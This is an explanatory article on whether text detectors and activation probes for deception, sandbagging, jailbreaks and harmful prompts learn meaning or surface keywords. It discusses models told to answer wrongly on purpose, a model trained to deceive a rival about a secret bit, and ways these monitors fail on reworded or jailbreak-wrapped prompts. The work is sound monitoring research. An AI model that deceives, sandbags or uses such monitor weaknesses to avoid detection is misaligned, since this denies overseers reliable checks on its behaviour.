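# Testing whether a text detector has learned meaning or keywords

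## What a detector may have learned instead of the meaning

A text detector is a classifier that scores a text for some property, such as being spam, being abusive or containing an instruction to deceive. Developers train it on labelled examples, some with the property and some without, and the training procedure looks for a rule that separates the two groups. That rule may have little to do with the property the developers had in mind. If every positive example happens to contain the word "wrongly" and no negative example does, the detector may learn a rule about that word, and testing it on more examples of the same kind won't show whether it has. Researchers often respond by rewording the texts, or by moving the sentence that shows the property to another place in the prompt, and showing that the detector still works. These tests are not enough, because several rules that have little to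 do with meaning would pass both.

The simplest detectors count words, while the most elaborate are whole language models fine-tuned for the job. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned models to detect lies and found that on unfamiliar kinds of lie they barely beat models that had only been prompted. Another kind of detector, the probe, is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, mostly used the vector at the last token of the prompt, because the model's attention mechanism lets that vector draw on everything before it.

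Most probes are linear. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the general form as a matrix multiplication plus a constant, which for a single yes-or-no property comes down to

score = w · h + b

where h is the activation vector, w a list of learned weights and b a constant. The probe multiplies and adds, and that is all. If a verdict depends on how words combine, the language model must have done the combining already.

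### From a score to a verdict

The detector flags every text that scores above a threshold. For example, three prompts that contain the cue (the stretch of text that carries the property) might score 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, while three harmless prompts score 0.6, −0.3 and −1.2. With a threshold of 0, the detector flags all three prompts that contain the cue, but also raises one false alarm. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the false alarm, but the detector then misses the prompt that scored 0.4.

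AUROC, the usual summary figure, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Three positives and three negatives make nine pairs. The cues at 2.1 and 0.9 score above all three harmless prompts, so six pairs are ranked correctly. The cue at 0.4 scores above two of the prompts but below the one at 0.6, which brings the total to eight and the AUROC to 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie counts as half a correct pair, and 0.5 is chance. Flipping the sign of every score turns 8/9 into 1/9, so a value near 0 means the ranking is reversed, not that information is missing. Jayabahu (2026) makes this point at length in *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

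The AUROC doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount. Subtracting 3 from all six scores leaves it at 8/9, but a threshold of 0 then catches nothing. *White Box Control at UK AISI* (Bloom and Cooney), a research update from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this happening with probes on Llama-3.3-70B, which separated two classes of answers with an AUROC of 100% although the zero threshold no longer fell between them. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues) set the threshold to give 1% false alarms on unrelated chat data, and caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. When the institute's team used this procedure on a hacking task, an AUROC of 99% corresponded to catching 88% of the positives, of which there were only 17, with 2% false alarms.

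An AUROC also depends on the negatives. Suppose we keep the three cues but replace the harmless prompts with three sentences that forbid what the cues demand, and these score 2.0, 1.5 and 0.7. The cue at 2.1 outscores all three, the cue at 0.9 outscores one and the cue at 0.4 outscores none, so the same detector now has an AUROC of 4/9, slightly worse than chance. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC on paraphrases against ordinary chat and still do this badly against sentences that forbid what the cues demand.

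### The inference from paraphrases

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) examines whether the activations of Qwen2-7B separate correct from incorrect answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. To check that the separation did not come from the style of the answers, the study trained a probe on original answers and tested it on paraphrased answers to other questions. The probe scored 0.926, which the paper describes as "confirming detection of correctness rather than style".

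Apart from the unchanged original, though, each paraphrase was the same answer with a stock opening such as "To be precise" or "Simply put" added. The result rules out a probe that depends on how an answer opens. But because the wording of the answer itself never changed, a probe that relied on cautious wording, for example, could also have passed, since correct answers in the benchmark tend to be cautious.

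*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) draws a narrower conclusion from a similar test. It treats transfer to three paraphrases of a question as a sign that a learned transformation captures an attribute "independently of the exact wording". A paraphrase test can support that much. In the vision-language model studied, the transformations carried over closely except in the earliest layers, which stayed sensitive to surface form, so the independence from wording depends on the layer.

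### A detector for instructions to answer wrongly

The rival explanations are easier to compare on one example. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a prompt tells a model to answer wrongly on purpose. Such prompts exist: to study sandbagging, the deliberate underperformance of a model on a test, researchers at the institute instructed Llama-3.3-70B to do its tasks "very very badly". The training set for the imagined detector pairs ordinary questions preceded by "Deliberately answer wrongly", or something close to it, with the same questions standing alone. Four texts then serve as tests:

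- the training cue, "Deliberately answer wrongly";
- a disjoint-vocabulary paraphrase, meaning one that shares no content word with the cue: "Make sure your reply misses the mark";
- a negation, "Never deliberately answer wrongly";
- a quotation, "Translate this sentence into French: 'Deliberately answer wrongly'".

A detector that has learned the intended property flags the cue and the paraphrase but does not flag the negation or the quotation. The table shows the verdicts to expect under each explanation of what the detector has learned.

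| What the rule responds to | Cue | Paraphrase | Negation | Quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact keywords | flag | pass | flag | flag |
| Soft keywords or topic | flag | probably flag | flag | flag |
| Format and register | flag | flag | flag | flag |
| Position | flag in the trained place | the same | the same | the same |
| An unordered collection of concepts | flag | flag | usually flag | flag |
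| The intended meaning | flag | flag | pass | pass |
| A different meaning with the same labels | flag | flag | pass | pass |

The crudest shortcut a detector may have learned is matching exact keywords, and this is plausible. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) trained a classifier only on counts of words and word pairs and reached an AUROC of 0.90–0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak detection. Wang and colleagues found that probes often flag harmless questions that contain alarming words. The paraphrase test catches this shortcut if the paraphrase shares no vocabulary with the training cues.

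Soft keywords are harder to exclude. Language models place words of similar use close together in the space of their activations, so "incorrectly" and "mistaken" lie near "wrongly". A rule that responds to anything in that neighbourhood will also respond to synonyms, even if it does not detect whether anyone has made a request. A detector can respond to the topic of a whole passage in the same way. Bloom and Cooney report that after a file in one transcript was described as "incorrectly redacted", their deception probe activated at each later mention of the file. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also concede that their probe sometimes responds to the topic of deception rather than the intent to deceive. A soft keyword rule is less certain to flag "misses the mark", since none of the three words is close to "wrongly" on its own. A probe on later layers would probably still flag it, because the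 model may have processed the idiom as a unit by then.

A detector could also have learned a rule about format, because all the positives in the training data contain a short command about how to reply and none of the negatives do. A detector that had learned this rule would flag all four test texts, and also "Answer in one sentence". Register, the style in which a text is written, can mislead in the same way. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, tested lie detectors based on text embeddings and found that they had learned to recognize which model wrote a text. The detectors caught 89% of the deceptive texts when the evaluation mixed texts from different models, but 2% when all the texts came from the same model.

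A detector may rely on position instead of meaning in two ways. It may respond to whatever text appears where the cues appeared in training. Moving the cue to the end of the prompt exposes this. It may also respond to prompt length, which is harder to catch. The positive prompts are one sentence longer than the negatives, so their last token comes later, and activations carry information about a token's position. Moving the cue doesn't change the length, so a detector that relies on length still passes the test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) trained a probe on pairs of prompts, one telling the model to underperform and the other telling it to help, and guarded against this problem by making both prompts the same length.

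A rule that looks for an unordered collection of concepts comes closer to meaning than any of the rules so far. It checks that intention, answering and error are all present and adds up the evidence, ignoring who should do what. "List the questions that people deliberately answer wrongly" contains all three concepts but asks for nothing improper. The rule might still get the negation right if training had given "never" a negative weight, which is why the table has "usually", but it would then fail on another sentence. Suppose the rule adds c for "wrongly" in place of "correctly" and n for "never", and flags any total above a threshold t. "Answer correctly" scores 0 and must pass, so t cannot be negative. "Answer wrongly" and "Never answer correctly" must both be flagged, so c and n must each exceed t. "Never answer wrongly" should pass, but it scores c + n, which exceeds 2t and therefore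 t, so no choice of weights gets all four sentences right.

A linear probe only adds up features, but it escapes this limit if the model has already combined the concepts into one feature. Jayabahu found such a case in Gemma-2-9B. The prompt gave two quantities and a rule for comparing them, and the outcome depended on which quantity was larger and whether the rule was for more or for fewer. At layers 8 and 16, probes could recover each of these two facts with an AUROC of 1.000, while a probe for the outcome stayed near chance (0.442 and 0.530). In deeper layers, probes could recover the outcome as well. A probe on an early layer may therefore have only the separate concepts to work with, even if the model later computes the relation between them. Linear probes can still recover some information about relations. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* reports that probes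 recover subject, verb and object separately from the activation at a sentence's final full stop.

The last two rows of the table are identical, so no result on the four texts can distinguish between them. For instance, a detector of requests for an unhelpful reply would classify all four texts correctly, and only a further text such as "Refuse to answer" would reveal the problem. Two properties are aliased when their labels match on every training example, which makes them indistinguishable in training. Probes add candidates that text classifiers do not have, because activations also reflect what the model is about to do. In the discussion under *White Box Control at UK AISI*, one commenter argued that with prompted sandbagging it is hard to know whether a probe detects instructions about sandbagging or cognition about it. The respondent cited the probe's training on simple true and false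 statements as evidence that it captured something like lying or wrongness, but conceded that this evidence was not strong.

### Invariance, sensitivity and three different claims

The claim that a detector has learned semantics is testable if we take it to mean both that the verdict stays the same when a text's form changes but its meaning doesn't, and that the verdict changes when the meaning changes but the form stays as close as possible to the original. Invariance tests, such as paraphrases and moved cues, check the first condition, and sensitivity tests, such as the negation and the quotation, check the second.

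Either half of the definition is easy to satisfy alone. A detector that flags every text passes all invariance tests on positive examples. A detector that has memorised its exact training sentences will correctly ignore most versions with a changed meaning, but it will also miss every paraphrase. Definitions in the literature sometimes include only the invariance half. For example, *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) defines "semantic persistence" as the invariance of a model's feature activations under paraphrasing. That suits its purpose of checking whether a paraphrase has preserved a text's content, but as a definition of what a detector has learned, it would admit soft keywords, format and unordered concepts. As the table shows, the usual pair of results (the detector works on paraphrases and on cues moved to the end) rules out little beyond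 exact keywords and a fixed slot.

Passing both kinds of test supports a claim only about the detector. When the detector is a probe, it is easy to mistake this for evidence about the language model. Three claims need separate evidence: that the information is in the activations, that the detector uses it, and that the model uses it.

Wang and colleagues found that probes can miss harmful prompts even when the underlying models can judge them correctly. When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, Gemma-3-4b, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B correctly judged between 96.5% and 99.5% of the prompts in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Probes on the same models, trained on a different collection, recognised only about 30% of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to draw on that understanding. The comparison suggests this but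 does not prove it, for two reasons. A direct question may prompt the model to compute a judgement that it does not compute when it only processes the request, so the vector given to the probe may not have contained that information. The accuracies were also measured at a fixed threshold, so part of the drop could come from a shift in all the scores.

Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires intervening on the model. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to conceal a secret bit from a "rival", and a probe fitted on examples from both honest and deceptive situations still recovered the true bit from the final layer with an AUROC of 1.000. He then steered the model by adding the direction from such a probe to its activations while it answered. When the added vector was up to 1.35 times the median length of the activation vectors, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.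 A larger vector did change many answers in Qwen2.5-14B. Jayabahu says this does not settle whether the model uses the bit, since adding the same vector on every trial could favour one answer.

How a model uses information can also change while the information stays the same. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares how models handle the question of who wrote a text before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Probes for authorship carried over with little change at the tokens of the text itself, but only partly at the position where the model forms its answer. A probe for deliberately wrong answers could similarly flag an instruction to answer wrongly, at the tokens where the instruction appears, even if the model then ignores it and answers correctly.

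## Measuring how far the words alone would get

The first step in testing a detector is to train a second classifier that can use only surface features of the text. If this text-only baseline separates positive from negative examples as well as the detector does, the detector's score on those examples is no evidence that it has learned meaning. The baseline should use the same training and test examples as the detector, and preferably be the same type of classifier, so that the two differ only in their input.

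### Five baselines

The simplest baseline counts words. Raw counts give a lot of influence to words such as "the", so most researchers use TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which favours words that few texts contain. In its simplest version, the value of a word in a text is

(number of times the word occurs in the text) × ln(N / n)

where N is the number of training texts and n the number of them that contain the word. Suppose the training set for the imagined detector has only four prompts. "Answer the question wrongly" and "Answer the riddle wrongly" are positive, while "Answer the question" and "Answer the riddle" are negative. "Answer" and "the" occur in all four prompts, so their value is ln(4/4) = 0. "Question", "riddle" and "wrongly" occur in two prompts each, which gives them a value of ln(4/2), or about 0.69. A logistic regression, a linear classifier of the kind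 that many probes use, then learns one weight per word. "Question" and "riddle" are equally common in both classes and get no weight, so the verdict depends entirely on "wrongly".

This classifier flags "Never answer the riddle wrongly". The word "never" didn't occur in training, so the classifier ignores it, and the remaining words are identical to the second training prompt.

Adding word pairs allows the classifier to learn that "not bad" differs from "bad". It doesn't help with "never answer wrongly", because "never" and "wrongly" aren't next to each other. Short character sequences help the classifier recognise a word in forms it has not met, since "wrongly", "wrongful" and the misspelt "wrongley" all contain "wrong". A fourth baseline uses only the length of the text. If it does well, the texts in the two classes differ in length, and the detector may have learned only that difference.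 For whole conversations, this baseline can use the number and length of the turns.

The fifth baseline averages static word embeddings. A static embedding is a fixed vector for each word, the same in every sentence, and words of similar use have similar vectors. If a text has n words with vectors e₁ to eₙ, a linear classifier trained on their average computes

score = w · (e₁ + … + eₙ) / n + b

Each word adds its own amount, w · e / n, regardless of the words around it, which makes this a pure soft keyword rule. When the detector is a probe, the embeddings can be the vectors that the language model looks up before its first layer.

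If word counts do as well as the detector, exact keywords are enough to solve the test set. If only the averaged embeddings do as well, soft keywords are enough. A detector that clearly beats both must be using something else on these texts, such as how the words combine.

### When the baseline does as well as the probe

The baseline does very well on many common datasets. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on publicly available safety datasets and found that the words alone reveal the label on many of them. On some, a probe was near its best performance after only 32 labelled examples. They therefore built their own datasets from pairs of texts that are identical except for the words that decide the label, but some clues remained. One dataset consists of true and false statements, including "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi" and the same statement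 with "Angelo". The true statement can be recognized because the two spellings of the name nearly match, and a classifier given only one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 on statements about given names.

When a words-only baseline ties with the probe, the test set cannot show whether the probe detects meaning or counts words. Suppose a test set has 100 positive and 100 negative texts, and "wrongly" occurs in 98 of the positives and none of the negatives. A rule that looks only for this word ranks those 98 above every negative and ties the other two with the negatives, so its AUROC is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. A perfect detector of meaning would score 1.00, but 200 texts are too few to tell these scores apart, so a probe that scored 0.99 could be doing either.

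*ObserverBench* (2026), a benchmark for tools that read a model's internal state, excludes an early test set because TF-IDF and a linear probe both solved it, even on a topic family absent from training. The test set contrasted unsafe practical help with harmless discussion of the same security topic. The paper notes that more examples with the same lexical structure would not have fixed the problem. Stronger conclusions need more evidence than such a tie. Wang and colleagues, for example, found that simple word-sequence classifiers matched their probes and that both failed on new kinds of data.

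### Test prompts that share their alarming words

A test set is better if the baseline does badly on it. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used XSTest, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmless requests. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 contrasting unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, and its contrast is "How can I kill a person?" Other safe types include figurative language, historical events and the privacy of fictional characters.

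Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe prompts on four base models, which are models that have not had instruction tuning. Each probe was a logistic regression on the activations of one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. To prevent a probe from memorising the alarming words of one type, he merged each safe type with its contrast to form eight groups, trained on seven and tested on the eighth, rotating through all of them. He chose the layer using only the seven training groups. The text-only classifiers went through the same rotation.

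A classifier using single words reached an average AUROC of 0.679, and adding word pairs raised this only to 0.680. The best of these classifiers used sequences of three to five characters and reached 0.728. The probes reached 0.878 to 0.931, and each beat the character classifier in all eight groups, by 0.15 to 0.20 on average. Tsatsos warns that his confidence intervals are too narrow because any two rounds share six of their seven training groups, but chance is unlikely to explain a win in every group with every model.

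Scores varied between groups. Length scored 0.508 overall, close to chance, but it ranged from 0.21 to 0.83 because the longer prompts were mostly unsafe in some groups and mostly safe in others. The classifier with word pairs reached 0.96 in one group. XSTest doesn't remove every textual clue in every group, so results for single groups are worth reporting along with the average.

The result rules out a probe that only detects alarming words, because these occur in both classes. A probe could still use soft keywords, adding a little to the score for any word close in meaning to "person" and subtracting a little for any word close to "software". It would then get the example pair right without relating the verb to its object, because both prompts contain "kill" but one has "person" where the other has "Python process". TF-IDF cannot do this with a word that is missing from its few hundred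 training prompts, so part of the probes' advantage may come from the model's knowledge of vocabulary.

### The same probes on OR-Bench

Tsatsos then trained each probe on all of XSTest and tested it on OR-Bench, another benchmark for excessive refusal. The test used 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are harmless and 655 toxic ones. The last two columns of the table show the share of prompts that each probe flagged at its default threshold of zero.

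| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Toxic prompts flagged | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% |
| Character sequences | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – |

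The margin over the text classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and for the Llama model the two confidence intervals overlapped. The probes flagged about a third of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but at most 3% of 500 ordinary instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy. With these ordinary instructions as the negatives, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.944.

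Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to the appearance of harm rather than to harm itself. We would expect this of soft keywords, although OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so some apparent false alarms may be labelling errors. The scores also shifted between datasets, so a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

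The words associated with the probes' training data offer another hint. Tsatsos took the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one and calculated which words in the model's vocabulary it points towards. For Qwen2.5-14B, these included "anonymous", "sex" and "rape", which all occur in unsafe prompts. For the two smallest models, the method produced only fragments of words, and Tsatsos bases no conclusion on it.

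His main question was whether a probe still works on models developed from the one it was trained on. He applied the probes unchanged to versions tuned to follow instructions and to versions trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027. A soft keyword rule could carry over just as well, so this stability does not show that the probes had learned meaning. On the versions trained on reasoning, the probes flagged 38–68% of the harmless but alarming prompts.

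### Removing the keywords from the test set

Researchers can filter the dataset they have instead of looking for one with shared words. An appendix to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* does this in two ways. The keyword-holdout test deletes every test example that contains any of the 50 words most useful to TF-IDF. The lexically matched test keeps equal numbers of positives and negatives with similar vocabulary. For this comparison, the study transferred probes from Qwen2.5-7B to the 3B model without using any labels from the 3B model. The table gives AUROCs.

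| Property | Classifier | Standard test | Keyword holdout | Lexically matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | TF-IDF | 0.904 | 0.751 | 0.706 |
| | Probe | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.852 |
| Sentiment | TF-IDF | 0.845 | 0.702 | 0.831 |
| | Probe | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.969 |
| Jailbreaking | TF-IDF | 0.982 | undefined | 0.828 |
| | Probe | 0.934 | undefined | 0.778 |
| Moderation | TF-IDF | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.725 |
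| | Probe | 0.836 | 0.907 | 0.767 |

The probes clearly hold up better than TF-IDF on toxicity and sentiment. However, the size of the gap on the keyword-holdout test is hard to interpret, because the filter removes the examples that TF-IDF finds easiest. This is bound to lower the baseline's score but may not lower the probe's. The filter also matches only exact words. If "kill" is on the list and "slaughter" isn't, texts with "slaughter" stay in the test set, and a soft keyword rule will still flag them. Passing the test therefore shows only that a probe doesn't need the 50 words on the list.

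For jailbreaking, the filter removed every positive example, so AUROC can't be calculated. The paper takes this as a sign that the jailbreak label in this dataset is strongly lexical, which is plausible given that TF-IDF had reached 0.982. But jailbreak prompts are often long, and a long prompt may contain one of the 50 listed words by chance, so the empty test set by itself doesn't prove that these words define the class. Either way, this dataset can't be used to measure how a jailbreak detector performs without those words.

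The matched test left a good deal of lexical information in place. TF-IDF still scored 0.71 to 0.83 on it, and would have fallen to about 0.5 if matching had eliminated lexical shortcuts entirely, as the paper claims. On jailbreaking, TF-IDF beat the transferred probe. Rerunning the baseline after matching shows how well the matching worked.

The study's TF-IDF baseline also improved with more training data. For toxicity, it scored 0.668 with 25 labelled examples, 0.836 with 500 and 0.904 with all of about 5,000. If a researcher trains the probe on thousands of examples and the baseline on a few hundred, the difference in training data will produce a gap in scores that has nothing to do with meaning.

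### Comparing at the same false-alarm rate

TF-IDF has to learn every word from the labelled examples, whereas a probe can build on everything the language model learned in training. A fairer baseline would also have some prior knowledge of language, and Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) included one in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They compared probes on 15 models with TF-IDF and with classifiers trained on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate, small language model computes for a whole text. All of them learned from the same examples. The comparison was uninformative on held-out prompts similar to the training data, because the probes scored at least 0.998 and even TF-IDF scored 0.96–0.98.

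The main test used 2,248 prompts whose wording points to the wrong class. The harmful ones were requests in slang or technical language, requests presented as part of a respectable argument, and jailbreaks. The harmless ones included ordinary requests placed inside the same jailbreak text, and instructions with a violent word added, such as a request for synonyms for "murder" in an essay.

Mishra and colleagues also tested whether a monitor catches more harmful prompts than the model itself refuses. A monitor can always catch more by flagging more, so they fixed the number of false alarms. The typical model refused 4.5% of the 536 harmless prompts, or about 24. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts, then counted how many harmful prompts it caught. The table shows medians over the 15 models, with 2,000 training examples per class and the probes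 reading the last token of the user's request. Latent Guard, an earlier monitor, compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for harmful and for harmless prompts.

| Classifier | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24% |
| Linear probe | 0.809 | 32% |
| Probe with one hidden layer | 0.809 | 36% |
| TF-IDF | 0.75 | 24% |
| Sentence embeddings, linear | 0.794 | 33% |
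| Sentence embeddings, one hidden layer | 0.811 | 35% |
| The model's own refusal | – | 32% |

The linear probe's AUROC is 0.060 higher than that of TF-IDF, but its lead over the linear classifier on sentence embeddings is only a quarter as large. With only 500 examples per class, the best probe scored 0.77, below the embedding classifier's 0.80. Someone who used only TF-IDF as a baseline would have credited the model's activations with information that a much smaller model also extracts from the text.

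The probes had a clear advantage on harmful requests wrapped in a respectable argument, where the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the linear embedding classifier's, and it was ahead in all 15 models. A second advantage is more doubtful. When only the harmless prompts with violent words counted towards the false-alarm limit, the linear probe caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the model's refusal did, while the best embedding classifier caught only 3 points more. The probe had learned to tolerate violent words, but at that threshold it flagged 59% of the harmless prompts in jailbreak wrapping, against 4% for the refusal.

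Neither a tie with sentence embeddings nor a tie with TF-IDF shows that the probe only counts words. The model that computes sentence embeddings takes word order into account and may represent some of the meaning. A classifier trained on averaged static embeddings would be a more informative comparison, because those embeddings represent similarity between words but not how the words combine. Neither Tsatsos nor Mishra and colleagues trained one. If such a classifier reached about 0.9 on XSTest with whole groups held out, soft keywords would be enough to explain the probes' lead over the character classifier, but if it stayed near 0.73, they would not be enough.

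## Holding out whole families of phrasing

When Tsatsos tested his probes on XSTest, he kept one whole group of prompts out of training. Many researchers instead shuffle all their texts and test on a random fifth of them. If several texts come from the same template, shuffling puts near-copies of training texts in the test set. Suppose the data for the imagined detector include "Deliberately answer this question about volcanoes wrongly" and 49 other sentences that differ only in the topic. A random split puts about 40 of them in the training set and ten in the test set. A detector that has memorised the shared wording but learned nothing about its meaning will flag all ten.

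Splitting the data by phrasing family tests the detector on wordings it was not trained on. A phrasing family is a group of texts made from one template or one way of wording the same content. Each family goes entirely into either the training set or the test set.

### What a random split hides

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes to recognise malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts in total. He first used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the texts at random into five parts and tests a probe on each part after training it on the other four. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996. When he held out a whole dataset at a time, it fell to 0.912. Across four models, the gap between the two methods was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

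Fomin attributes the gap to probes that recognise the dataset rather than the attack. After he merged two similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a prompt's source often revealed its label. A separate classifier identified the source from the activations 89% of the time. But a gap of 12.5 points remained on five datasets that contained both classes, so single-class datasets can't explain the whole gap.

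Part of the gap may also come from how he calculated the AUROC. A dataset with only one class has no AUROC, so he ranked the held-out prompts from all datasets together. The scores in that ranking came from 17 different probes, and a shift between their scales would lower the result. Each family should therefore contain both positives and matched negatives, so that it has its own AUROC. Matched negatives are harmless examples that share the position, format or words of a positive.

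Leakage, the presence of near-copies on both sides of a split, can also lower a score. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B to detect whether a passage contradicts what the model knows. The data came in pairs, with each passage appearing once with the real answer and once with a false one. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other, which had the opposite label, in the test set. At layer 8, accuracy was 0.244, far below chance. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split raised it to 0.56. The probe had apparently learned to recognise the passages, so it gave the test version the label of the training version, which was wrong.

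Other comparisons are harder to interpret. Jayabahu trained probes to tell whether a prompt contained an instruction to deceive. The probes scored 0.989–1.000 with a random split, but only 0.66–0.95 when he held out both the wording of the instruction and the episodes (individual rounds of the game in his experiment). The stricter split also left fewer training examples (1,260 instead of 2,100) and fewer wordings (three instead of five), so leakage may not explain the whole difference.

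Sometimes the split makes little difference. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) used probes to detect errors introduced into problems, such as a wrong unit. Keeping all variants of a problem on the same side of the split changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003 in any of five models. The probes also scored above 0.91 on every type of error held out of training. A random split would have given the right answer here, but the researchers had to try the stricter split to know that.

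### Splitting, choosing and freezing

The procedure has five steps:

1. Assign each text to a family according to the template, author or generating prompt behind it.
2. Keep all paraphrases of an item, together with their matched negatives, in the same family.
3. Set one family aside. Use only the other families to choose the layer, the readout position (the token or tokens whose activations the probe reads) and the threshold.
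4. Train the probe on these other families with the chosen settings, then freeze it.
5. Score the family that was set aside, and return to step 3 with the next one.

How to define a family depends on what the detector might recognise instead of the property. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish human writing from that of language models. The classifiers could have learned the habits of individual authors instead, so the study grouped the data by author and kept each person's texts in the same fold as the model-written texts matched to them. If a language model wrote the dataset, it makes sense to group texts by the prompt that generated them, because texts from one prompt often share a structure. Different families may still share vocabulary, which requires a separate check.

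Data can also fall into families by both wording and question. If 100 questions each appear in eight wordings, holding out one wording still leaves all 100 questions in the training set. A strict test uses both a new wording and new questions.

Step 3 needs a second rotation inside the first. With eight families, the researcher sets one aside and compares the candidate layers on the remaining seven, training on six and testing on the other, until each has been the test family. Repeating this for each of the eight families with five candidate layers requires 8 × 7 × 5 = 280 small probes, plus eight final ones. The procedure takes little compute because the language model has to process each text only once.

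*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) calls this nested cross-validation and extends the rule to preprocessing, calibration and the decision of when to stop training, none of which may depend on the held-out data. Otherwise the researcher picks the highest of many test scores, which is usually partly due to luck.

### Five wordings of one instruction

Jayabahu applied this kind of test to a game in which either an ally or a rival asks Gemma-2-9B for a secret bit. The instructions come in five wordings, each with an honest version and a matching deceptive one. The probe reads the last token of the prompt and classifies the instruction as honest or deceptive. He trained it on four wordings and tested it on new episodes that used the fifth.

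Four of the five wordings contain words that reveal which version is which, such as "truth" and "falsehood" or "disclose" and "withhold". The fifth, by design, has no such words. Its two versions differ only in the value the model should report for each bit, roughly "for 0, report 1" versus "for 0, report 0". The table gives the AUROC on each held-out wording.

| Wording held out | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 | Layer 42 (final) |
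|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.942 |
| 5 (no telltale words) | 0.404 | 0.501 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.867 |

The probe scored at least 0.974 on every wording at layers 24 and 32, but at layers 8 and 16 it failed on the wording without telltale words.

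This failure suggested that the probe on the early layers depended on those words. If so, a probe trained on one wording with telltale words should work on another such wording, but not on the wording without them. Jayabahu wrote down this prediction, then trained a probe on each wording alone and tested it on each of the others, for 20 ordered pairs in all. At layer 8, the averages matched the prediction.

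| Training wording | Test wording | Pairs | AUROC | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With telltale words | With telltale words | 12 | at least 0.801 | 0.948 |
| With telltale words | Without | 4 | 0.409–0.564 | 0.497 |
| Without | With telltale words | 4 | 0.053–0.721 | 0.463 |

The AUROC of 0.053 came from a probe trained on the wording without telltale words and tested on the wording with the strongest ones. The probe had learned a difference between the honest and deceptive instructions, but that difference was reversed in the test wording.

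Exact keywords probably do not explain the 12 successful pairs, since a probe that had learned only "falsehood" would not be expected to respond to "withhold". A soft keyword rule could respond to both, because both words suggest that something is wrong or missing. That rule is not enough to explain the results at layers 24 and 32, where the probe also recognised a wording built to contain no such words. Because the model usually followed the instruction, the probe may still have detected something other than the instruction, such as that the model was about to lie.

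The pattern changed with depth in ways Jayabahu had not predicted. At layer 12, probes did even worse between the two kinds of wording, averaging 0.397 when tested on the wording without telltale words and 0.233 when trained on it. By layer 20, all 20 pairs scored at least 0.962, but the worst pair fell back to 0.699 at layer 24. The wording without telltale words was also the hardest to recognise at every depth in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, although average scores on it did not fall below chance in those models. These results come from five wordings from one bank, and Jayabahu notes that a different set of wordings with telltale words could produce the same pattern for another reason.

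### Why the average misleads

The five scores at layer 8 average 0.87, which misleadingly suggests a good detector with a slight weakness. In four of the five folds, the probe had to recognise a wording with telltale words after training on three others of that kind. Only the remaining fold tested whether it could recognise a wording without such words, and there it failed. Jayabahu therefore argues against averaging the folds as if they were interchangeable.

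The average also depends on which wordings are in the bank. If he had added five more wordings with telltale words and the probe had done as well on them as on the first four, the average would have risen from 0.87 to 0.93, even though the probe would have been no better at recognising an instruction without those words.

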